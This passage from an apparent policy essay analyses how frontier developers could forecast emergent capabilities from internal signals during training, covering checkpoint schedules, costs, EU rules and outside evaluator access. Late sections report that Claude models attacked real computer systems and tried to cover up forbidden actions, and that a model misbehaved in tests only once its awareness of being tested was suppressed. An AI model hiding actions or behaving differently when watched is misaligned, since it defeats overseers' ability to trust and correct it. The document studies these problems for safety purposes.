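A registered test requires someone to save the checkpoints, measure them while training continues, and pay for the work. Anyone can practise on models with public checkpoints, but those models are much smaller than frontier models. The developer of a closed model decides who gets access and to what, although European law has begun to limit that choice.

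### Models with public checkpoints

Pythia offers 154 checkpoints for each model, and its largest model has 12 billion parameters. Newer releases include larger models. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint of models with up to 32 billion parameters, along with the data and code. In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team released what it calls the full training history of a 70-billion-parameter model.

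Training a standard transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. K2-V2 processed about 12 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 12 times as many.

Some large open models have checkpoints that are too far apart to show when an ability appeared. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model that grew from 2 billion to 120 billion parameters in four stages, with one public release per stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also describe releases organised around the main stages of training.

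The most useful recent suite for experiments may be the one released with *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026), which has 386 training states from smaller models, with up to 3 billion parameters. The main models generate text by removing noise, but three have counterparts that predict the next token in the usual way. Each state includes the running averages that the optimizer uses to set its next step, as well as the position in the data, so anyone can resume training from it. The learning rate stays constant after the warm-up, so a copy that branches off partway isn't tied to a planned decrease in the rate. Researchers could continue training 20 copies from one checkpoint to test when the timing of an ability becomes fixed.

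Public suites rarely repeat a large training run, mostly because of the cost. This limits what researchers can learn from them about the timing of capability gains. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour. Training it ten times with different random seeds would cost over $27 million.

### Closed models and the European rules

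Outsiders see much less of a closed model's training. In 2025, Anthropic let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, according to the model's system card. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States also test some models before release, usually in versions close to the final one. With one snapshot, or a few late ones, evaluators can find a dangerous ability but can't tell whether an internal signal changed before the ability appeared.

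The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers testing during training. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the most capable models. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the drafters said they assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

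Signatories commit to "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose and justify the trigger points, which might be dates, stages of development or amounts of training computation. Automated tests are enough for these evaluations. Signatories must also complete a full risk assessment, at least before they put the model on the market, and this has stricter requirements. The evaluation team gets access to activations and gradients "as appropriate", and outside evaluators normally take part.

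The code therefore provides for internal measurements mainly at the end of training, when it is too late to forecast what will emerge during the run. But its list of possible trigger points is open-ended, so a signatory could add an alarm based on internal measurements. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached, which they can give as a range of dates or a probability distribution. These estimates are scorable capability forecasts, but they concern whole models rather than steps within a run.

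Developers' full tests can be far apart. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that, as of November 2025, Anthropic ran its full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of fine-tuning. If a developer applied the fourfold rule within a single training run that used computation at a constant rate, a test on day 20 would be followed by one on day 80. An ability that appeared on day 54 could then go unnoticed for 26 days.

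The European Commission has had the power to demand access to models since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Detailed rules on how developers must provide access took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft rules mentioned source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*).

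A demand for weights could in principle extend to saved checkpoints, but it is unclear whether a half-trained version counts as "the general-purpose AI model concerned", the wording used in the European Commission's *Article 92*. The same article lets the EU's AI Office first open a "structured dialogue" about a developer's internal testing, which may be an easier way to learn whether the developer made any forecasts. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August. With 36 people in its evaluation unit, the EU would struggle to follow several training runs day to day.

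### How often to save a checkpoint

The spacing depends on how much warning the signal gives. In Howe's small networks, the alarm came a median of 84.3% of the way to the event. Nobody knows whether that fraction holds for large models, but it gives a number to plan with. If a run lasts 90 days and an ability appears on day 54, the alarm would come on day

0.843 × 54 ≈ 45.5,

leaving about eight and a half days. For the middle half of Howe's runs, the same calculation gives between 7.3 and 9.5 days, and for the run with the shortest relative lead it gives 5.5.

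Some of that time passes before anyone knows about the alarm. The signal may cross its threshold just after the developer saves a checkpoint, so a whole interval can pass before the next one. Staff or software then have to load the checkpoint, measure the signal and report the result. The table shows the warning left in the worst case, assuming that these steps take one day and that the developer saves checkpoints at equal intervals.

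| Checkpoints in 90 days | Interval | Warning if one checkpoint triggers the alarm | Warning if the alarm needs two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 days | 3.0 days | None: the alarm comes 1.5 days late |
| 50 | 1.8 days | 5.7 days | 3.9 days |
| 100 | 0.9 days | 6.6 days | 5.7 days |
| 200 | 0.45 days | 7.0 days | 6.6 days |

Going from 20 checkpoints to 100 makes a large difference, but going from 100 to 200 adds less than a day. Beyond that point, speeding up measurement and reporting is more useful.

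Even a week is short compared with the 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, that the European code gives as an appropriate minimum for most full evaluations. At Howe's fraction, an ability would have to appear about 178 days into training to allow four weeks' warning, and that is nearly twice the length of this run. The developer would therefore have to prepare the full evaluation in advance or pause training after an alarm.

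Saving checkpoints at equal intervals also works badly for abilities that appear early. If the warning time is a fixed share of the elapsed time, it is less than 19 hours for an ability that appears on day 5. With 200 equally spaced checkpoints, more than half of that time could pass before the next save.

It is better to let the intervals grow as training continues. In Howe's runs, the event typically came at 1.19 times the step of the alarm. To be sure of at least one checkpoint between the two, a developer needs each checkpoint to come no later than 1.19 times the step of the one before. From day 1 to day 90, this takes only

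log 90 / log 1.19 ≈ 26

checkpoints. With 26, though, the first checkpoint after the alarm might come just before the event. If the developer instead saves whenever the elapsed time has grown by 3%, the wait for the next checkpoint is never more than about a sixth of the lead. This takes about 152 checkpoints over the same period, a little fewer than Pythia has. The interval would be under four hours on day 5 and a little over a day on day 45.

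The ratio of 1.19 is also a quick check on existing checkpoint suites. Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 are too far apart, and Howe saw copying appear between them. Oba and colleagues released checkpoints every 40 billion tokens, which is close enough only after about 210 billion tokens. Induction would probably have formed long before then, since Olsson and colleagues saw it form within the first 5 billion.

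*Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026), the first version of the study that compared five internal measures, used a better schedule. It saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000, and every 2,000 after that. A run of 100,000 steps needs only about 206 checkpoints on this schedule, which satisfies the ratio from about step 530 onwards.

Researchers may also skip checkpoints that are available. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints of Olmo 3, and for most of pretraining each was taken at twice the training step of the previous one. This spacing is reasonable for describing how a model develops, but an alarm and the capability gain it warns of could easily fall between the same two checkpoints.

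### What the test would cost

The estimates below are for a hypothetical training run of a trillion-parameter model, with all parameters active for every token, on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Ettinger and colleagues ran their H100 chips at about 41% of full speed, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the run needs about 42 million chip-hours, which at $2 per hour would cost a little over $80 million, not counting crashes and restarts. The cost would differ on newer chips, but most of the percentages below would stay the same.

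Storage is cheap. Developers usually release weights at two bytes per parameter, and *Reversible Foundations* found that its file sizes matched this almost exactly. One checkpoint of the invented model therefore takes up 2 terabytes, and 200 checkpoints take up 400 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing all 200 for a year costs $96,000.

To resume training from a checkpoint, the developer needs the optimizer's saved state as well as the model's weights. This state commonly includes two running averages and a more precise copy of each weight, at four bytes each. With the two-byte weight itself, the total is 14 bytes per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, 200 full checkpoints would occupy 2,800 terabytes and cost about $670,000 a year to store. Keeping the full state for only every tenth checkpoint would reduce that to about $67,000 and still leave 20 checkpoints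 from which training could resume.

Reading the activations costs almost nothing. Running a model on existing text takes about a third as much computation per token as training it. For a million tokens at each of 200 checkpoints, the share of the training cost is

(200 × 10⁶) / (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 0.0000067,

which is less than a hundred-thousandth, or about $500. Saving the activations is another matter. A transformer of this size might have 120 layers with 26,000 activations each, so a million tokens would produce over 6 terabytes of numbers, three times the size of the checkpoint. The program should compute the signal as it goes and discard the rest.

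Some signals need much more computation than others. Billa timed five measures on a model with 405,000 parameters. Effective rank took about one second per checkpoint, the local learning coefficient 11 seconds, and the effective rank of a matrix built from the gradients 85 seconds. Billa estimated the local learning coefficient with 500 small changes to the weights, each requiring a gradient. If each gradient used 100,000 tokens in the invented run, the estimates would use 50 million tokens per checkpoint, or 0.1% of the training computation. This is still a small share, but it is about 150 times as much computation as reading activations.

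Most of the money would go on measuring the events, testing rival forecasts and calibrating the alarm.

| Item | Assumption | Share of training cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing weights | 200 checkpoints for one year | 0.1% | $96,000 |
| Reading activations | 1 million tokens per checkpoint | Under 0.001% | About $500 |
| Local learning coefficient | 50 million tokens per checkpoint | 0.1% | $80,000 |
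| Fine-tuning for one capability | 100 million tokens per checkpoint | 0.2% | $160,000 |
| Fine-tuning for 12 capabilities | The same for each | 2.4% | $1.9 million |
| Feature dictionaries | One layer, a billion tokens per checkpoint | 0.8% | $600,000 |
| Agentic evaluations | A billion tokens per checkpoint | 3.3% | $2.7 million |
| Small calibration runs | 45 runs at a thousandth of the compute | 4.5% | $3.6 million |
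| Staff | Six people for six months | 1.5% | $1.2 million |

Together, these costs come to about $10 million, or 13% of the training cost, including fine-tuning for all 12 capabilities. A developer that paid only for storage, activations, small runs and staff would spend about 6% of the training cost.

The feature dictionaries are sparse autoencoders, which researchers may have to retrain as the model's internal features change. The estimate assumes a dictionary of a million features. Most of the compute goes to running the large model to produce the activations, and using ten times as much text would raise the total to about 8%. Retraining only at every tenth checkpoint would reduce it again.

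Another option is to train one dictionary on many checkpoints together. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) did this with 32 checkpoints at a time, for models with up to 7 billion parameters. Twenty of its 32 Pythia checkpoints came before step 10,000. But a dictionary that covers the whole run can't be trained until the run ends, so it could be used for a held-out test but not a live forecast.

In an agentic evaluation, the model works through a long task with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The estimate assumes 100 tasks, ten attempts at each, a million tokens per attempt, and that generating text uses the chips five times less efficiently than training does. Early in pretraining, a model would fail all these tasks, so testing every tenth checkpoint might be enough and would take about 0.3% of the training compute. This would leave gaps of several days in the record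 of when the ability appeared, but the developer could fill them in later by testing the saved weights.

Published figures for evaluation costs are scarce. For one stage of post-training, Ettinger and colleagues spent 36 hours training on several sets of 256 chips, followed by about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. They call the share of chip time used for post-training and repeated evaluation "non-trivial". The headline cost of most models omits this chip time and usually covers only the training.

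The largest item is the fleet of 45 small runs, the same number as in Howe's main experiment. Each network could have about 32 billion parameters and process 320 billion tokens with a thousandth of the invented run's compute. Howe's language-model experiments used 118 runs in total, counting the trap language and the blind tests, and that many runs at this scale would use nearly 12% of the invented run's compute. If each run used a ten-thousandth instead, 45 runs would use about 0.45%, but fewer of the registered capabilities would appear in them.

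Developers train small models to forecast the loss of large ones, as OpenAI did before GPT-4, so part of this fleet may already exist. But these models usually differ in size, and forecasting loss gives developers no reason to block any of them. Developers would have to add repeated seeds and blocked runs, which are trained without the data that a capability needs. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most useful thing developers could take from the study.

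The staff estimate assumes a full cost of $400,000 per person per year. Neither the staff cost nor the price of storage per parameter falls for smaller models. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the hypothetical model used 50 billion of its trillion parameters per token, training would cost about $4 million. Storing the weights would cost 2.4% of that and staff 30%, while the percentage for reading activations would hardly change.

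### Three ways to give outsiders access

In the first arrangement, outside researchers work at the developer's site. The European code mentions on-premise access and developer-provided hardware as ways to let outsiders test a model that is on the market. Researchers on site can notice and investigate failed measurements. But they need security clearance before training starts and have to stay throughout it, since arranging a visit after an alarm could take all the time left before the model gains the capability. They would also see details of the training that the developer wants to keep secret.

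In the second option, modelled on the earthquake tests, the developer runs the outsiders' frozen program on every checkpoint and sends the output to a third party. The weights stay with the developer and the result can arrive within hours, so this option works best when the signal gives little advance warning.

Its weakness is that outsiders can't see which checkpoint the developer used. The developer could publish a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, and an auditor could later rerun the program on a random sample. Suppose the developer reported false results for 10 of 200 checkpoints. An auditor who rechecked 20 would have a 66% chance of finding at least one false result, and rechecking 40 would raise that to 90%. Reading activations takes little compute, so the auditor could recheck all 200 if the developer had kept the weights.

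Keeping the checkpoints creates a security problem. Under the European code, signatories must keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the copies and limit who can access them. Two hundred checkpoints give a thief many more files to steal, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A developer could delete most of them once the forecasts have closed and the auditor has finished, but nobody could then use the deleted checkpoints to test a signal discovered later.

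The third arrangement is to release the checkpoints after a delay of perhaps a year or two, when the model is no longer near the frontier. Moving the data is easy because 400 terabytes take less than four days over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Any number of teams could then try their own signals at their own expense. By then everyone would know what the model can do, so delayed release supports held-out tests at best. Release is also irreversible, which rules it out for checkpoints that have a dangerous ability or that someone could easily fine-tune to gain one.

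A developer could combine the three by running registered code during training, letting an auditor recheck the results on site, and later releasing the early checkpoints that pose little risk. The parties should also agree on a date for publishing the results. For outside tests of models already on the market, the European code generally lets a signatory delay or block publication for at most 30 business days. A similar limit, counted from the end of training, would stop a developer from withholding a failed forecast indefinitely.

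## Why developers have rarely run or published such tests

No developer appears to have published a registered test of an internal signal on a frontier run, or explained why not. Outsiders see only what developers choose to release, so the lack of papers doesn't prove that nobody has run a test. If developers had privately run ten tests, each with a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would still be a 35% chance that outsiders had heard of none.

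Developers keep related measurements private. OpenAI first released a record of its models' pretraining losses in November 2026, although the record starts with GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "labs rarely share this kind of data" and that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic therefore probably makes forecasts that it doesn't publish, but nothing indicates that they use internal signals.

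Private monitoring may also fall short of a prospective test. An engineer who sees a probe's reading rise during a training run before an ability appears has learned something useful. To persuade outsiders, the engineer would also need a prediction rule fixed in advance and a list of the signals that failed, but may have no reason to record either. Companies could therefore do plenty of informal monitoring and still have almost nothing to publish as a test.

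### Secrecy

Competitors can tell from training results how far a developer has got. When OpenAI released its loss record, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

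The record gives the average loss per token of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token was 37% for GPT-3.5, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the unreleased model.

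Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own record, which the technology outlet 机器之心 lists in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. The best of three unreleased models reached 0.225. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, though they look far better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token.

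The most direct evidence of secrecy comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models and developers, had unusually deep access for this study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who suspects that the redacted material includes Anthropic's loss figures. If he is right, Anthropic published some of the redacted material within a month.

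Secrecy is a good explanation for why developers rarely publish such tests, but it hardly explains why they rarely run them. A developer could also reveal part of the result without naming the signal, by publishing a hash of its forecasts beforehand and letting an auditor announce how many came true. Readers would then have to trust the auditor's judgement that the forecasts were hard enough to be worth making.

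### What the loss records can't show

Both companies published one number for each finished model, not the curve for each training run, so nobody can use these records to tell when an ability appeared during a run or whether an internal signal changed first. The records are also retrospective, and people already disagree about what they mean.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心. METR did not find an equal speed-up in a broad index of capabilities.

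In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong offers the more mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the set of test code is small, as OpenAI admits.

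A registered forecast of the next few models' losses would help settle the matter. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at 0.156 a year, but would take almost a year and a half at the older rate. If OpenAI was only catching up, progress should slow once it has used up the backlog.

Pachocki did make one prediction, that further "transformative capabilities" will come at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. This prediction can't be scored because it doesn't specify which capabilities will appear. Pachocki adds, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

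Cotra and her co-authors also discuss what more data would help interpret the trend. For testing internal signals, the most useful addition would be loss and capability scores at successive checkpoints of a single training run.

### Capability gained after pretraining

Another explanation is that pretraining is no longer the best place to look for such signals. Kaplan first objects that a limit on loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. The table gives the figures reported by 机器之心. Capability is measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The losses are comparable only within each company.

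| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. They gained 15 and 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

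Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures of progress, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers to provide a reward for reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

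These results give good reason to doubt that a signal from pretraining could predict everything a finished model will do. The near-identical losses suggest that GPT-4o and o1 came from nearly the same pretrained network. If so, any internal signal read at the end of pretraining would have been nearly the same for both and couldn't have predicted the 15-point difference.

But this is a reason to move the test to reinforcement learning rather than drop it. An internal signal might add more there, because pretraining loss is a weak predictor in that setting. Kaplan would still use loss as an early warning, alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

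### What interpretability teams chose to do instead

The people best placed to run these tests are interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network. Those at two leading developers have turned to problems that yield useful results sooner.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents needed to be explained. One of the team's aims is to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. This is close to forecasting an emergence event, but it concerns a model's inclinations more than its capabilities.

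Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) regret spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and judging them largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. The scores improved, but the team felt it had learned little about whether the method could make activations understandable. The team had also predicted that probes built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and it learned more from finding that they mostly didn't.

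*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends tying research to a proxy task, an objective task that shows whether a method brings the real goal closer. A registered forecast would be a good proxy task because it produces a score that the team can't explain away. But the paper also recommends starting with the simplest methods and adding complexity only if those fail. A team that followed this advice would first try forecasting from loss or fine-tuning, and might never test internal signals.

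One commenter on the post objected to the change, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody can say in advance how a breakthrough will be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller, practical steps. The search for precursors depends on the kind of basic research the first commenter defended, because researchers have to work out how an ability forms before anyone can watch for its parts.

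Both teams were trying to understand networks in full before their priorities changed, but even then they published no forecast of this kind. At that time they probably lacked methods more than interest. Neel Nanda, first author of the DeepMind post, also led the 2023 grokking study, which had no theory of when the jump would come.

### Behavioural tests answer the release question

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the finished model can do, and the obvious way to find out is to test it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, some developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider too dangerous without safeguards. These frameworks also specify when the developer will test for those capabilities and how the results affect development and release. An internal precursor would give only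 a probability that a capability is coming, and the developer would still have to run the behavioural test.

A delay after training can also replace some of the lead time that a warning signal would give. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers keep each new frontier model out of AI research for a number of days after training, so that evaluators can test it first. A week's delay gives evaluators as much time as a warning a week before training ends, and it doesn't depend on an unproven signal. But the developer loses a week of the model's working life, and the delay doesn't help if the model can already do harm during training or if somebody steals a checkpoint.

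Behavioural tests are also imperfect, because their results depend on how well evaluators draw out an ability. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* therefore gives two forecasts for each of three agent benchmarks, one for models with basic prompts and tools and one for models with an optimised set-up.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Nanda, Engels and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their motivating example, because it misbehaved in Anthropic's tests only after researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretraining makes alignment easier, and that limiting pretraining could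 therefore backfire by pushing developers towards heavier reinforcement learning. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges, so that awareness may partly explain its lower score.

Lindsey expects models to become harder to judge from their outputs and written reasoning, because newer ones do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This is a strong reason to measure activations, but a weaker reason to use them for forecasting. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, internal measurements corrected a score for a model that already existed.

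### Few known precursors, and more runs than before

Even a developer that wanted to forecast a dangerous ability would struggle to choose a signal. Researchers know the parts of an induction circuit, but nobody has published a comparable list for planning a cyberattack or designing a pathogen. Loss isn't an adequate substitute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers whom Mowshowitz quotes, said in response to OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted where capabilities would fall on its loss axis.

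The lack of precursors explains why developers have not forecast dangerous abilities, but not why they have not forecast harmless ones. A full test might add 13% to the cost of training, but reading activations takes little compute, so a developer could have registered a forecast for induction in a frontier run at almost no cost. The forecast would also have revealed little of commercial value. Probably nobody did so because developers already know that every large language model will learn induction early in training, so the forecast would have been useful only to people studying forecasting.

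The other scientific obstacle is that each frontier run happens only once, although the runs now come faster. The models that Anthropic trained in 2026, including the three unreleased ones, have seven different pretraining losses between 0.250 and 0.225. Some may be continuations of others, but there were probably several separate large runs. Most of the Claude models released that year also used less than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had generally assumed. A developer that fixed one forecasting rule in January could perhaps have tested it on several large models by December. Making twelve forecasts in each of five runs would provide much better evidence than making twelve in a single run.

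### What a forecast could cost the developer

Developers may avoid these tests because they fear the results. A registered forecast can fail in public, and even a good signal would produce some wrong forecasts, which could easily attract more attention than the correct ones. No developer has given this reason, so it is an inference from the position developers are in.

A correct forecast could be more awkward, because critics could later use it against the developer. Suppose a test predicts that a model will soon gain a dangerous ability, the developer continues training, and the model gains the ability as predicted. If somebody later misuses the model, critics can point out that the developer knew. A developer that had not run the test could not be accused of ignoring its result. Safety frameworks mainly set out what developers must do about capabilities a model already has, and it is unclear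 what a developer should do about one that the model has an 80% chance of gaining next week.

Kaplan's second objection to a limit on loss supports part of this inference. Once a measurement is subject to a limit, developers have a reason to distort it, and because customers don't pay for a low loss, a developer gives up almost nothing by making it look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or add a second training objective, without weakening the finished model. Davidmanheim thinks loss would still be harder to game than most alternatives. Internal signals have the same problem, probably in a worse form. No customer would notice if a probe didn't trigger an alarm, and a developer that had to pause at every alarm would be tempted to choose signals that rarely trigger one.

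### Which explanations hold up

Most of the evidence concerns neighbouring matters, such as loss records and research plans. The table separates what each explanation could account for.

| Explanation | Evidence | Why developers don't run tests | Why they don't publish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Developers' statements and redactions | Hardly explains it | Explains it well |
| Capability comes from reinforcement learning | Loss and capability figures | Explains it for pretraining only | Doesn't explain it |
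| Other research priorities | The teams' own statements | Explains it since about 2025 | Hardly explains it |
| Behavioural tests are enough | Safety frameworks | Explains part of it | Doesn't explain it |
| Few known precursors | Pachocki's admission and the gap in the literature | Explains it for dangerous abilities | Doesn't explain it |
| Fear of the result | None that is direct | Could explain it | Could explain it |

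Developers have probably seldom run tests with rules fixed in advance because they knew of no precursor for the abilities they worried about, and they already had behavioural tests for the decisions they had to make. They probably also keep any informal monitoring secret. Fear of the result may matter just as much, but a developer would be unlikely to admit it, so the lack of evidence for this is hard to interpret.

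### What would change the incentives

When one company discloses information, others may follow. Anthropic published its loss record 12 days after OpenAI did, and commentators then called on Google to do the same. A developer that registered a forecast might put similar pressure on its rivals, particularly if it earned credit for registering the forecast and not only if the forecast proved correct.

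Outside evaluators could hold the sealed forecasts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心. The evaluators at Anthropic will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. Scoring a sealed forecast would be a small addition to that job, and would let someone outside the developer know which tests it has run.

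METR's agreement with Anthropic suggests a way to handle trade secrets. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any conclusion depended on the redacted parts. Under the same terms, an evaluator could publish a signal's number of hits and false alarms while the developer kept the signal secret.

A developer could make a correct alarm less burdensome by agreeing beforehand on a modest response, such as running the full behavioural evaluation early and tightening security around the checkpoints. It would be reasonable for an alarm to trigger a pause only after the signal had a record of correct predictions. If experimental signals triggered a pause from the start, developers would have a strong reason not to test them.

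Anthropic could try this soon. In late November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. That is probably enough time to freeze a program that already works on smaller models, write down a dozen forecasts and give them to an outside evaluator before the run begins.
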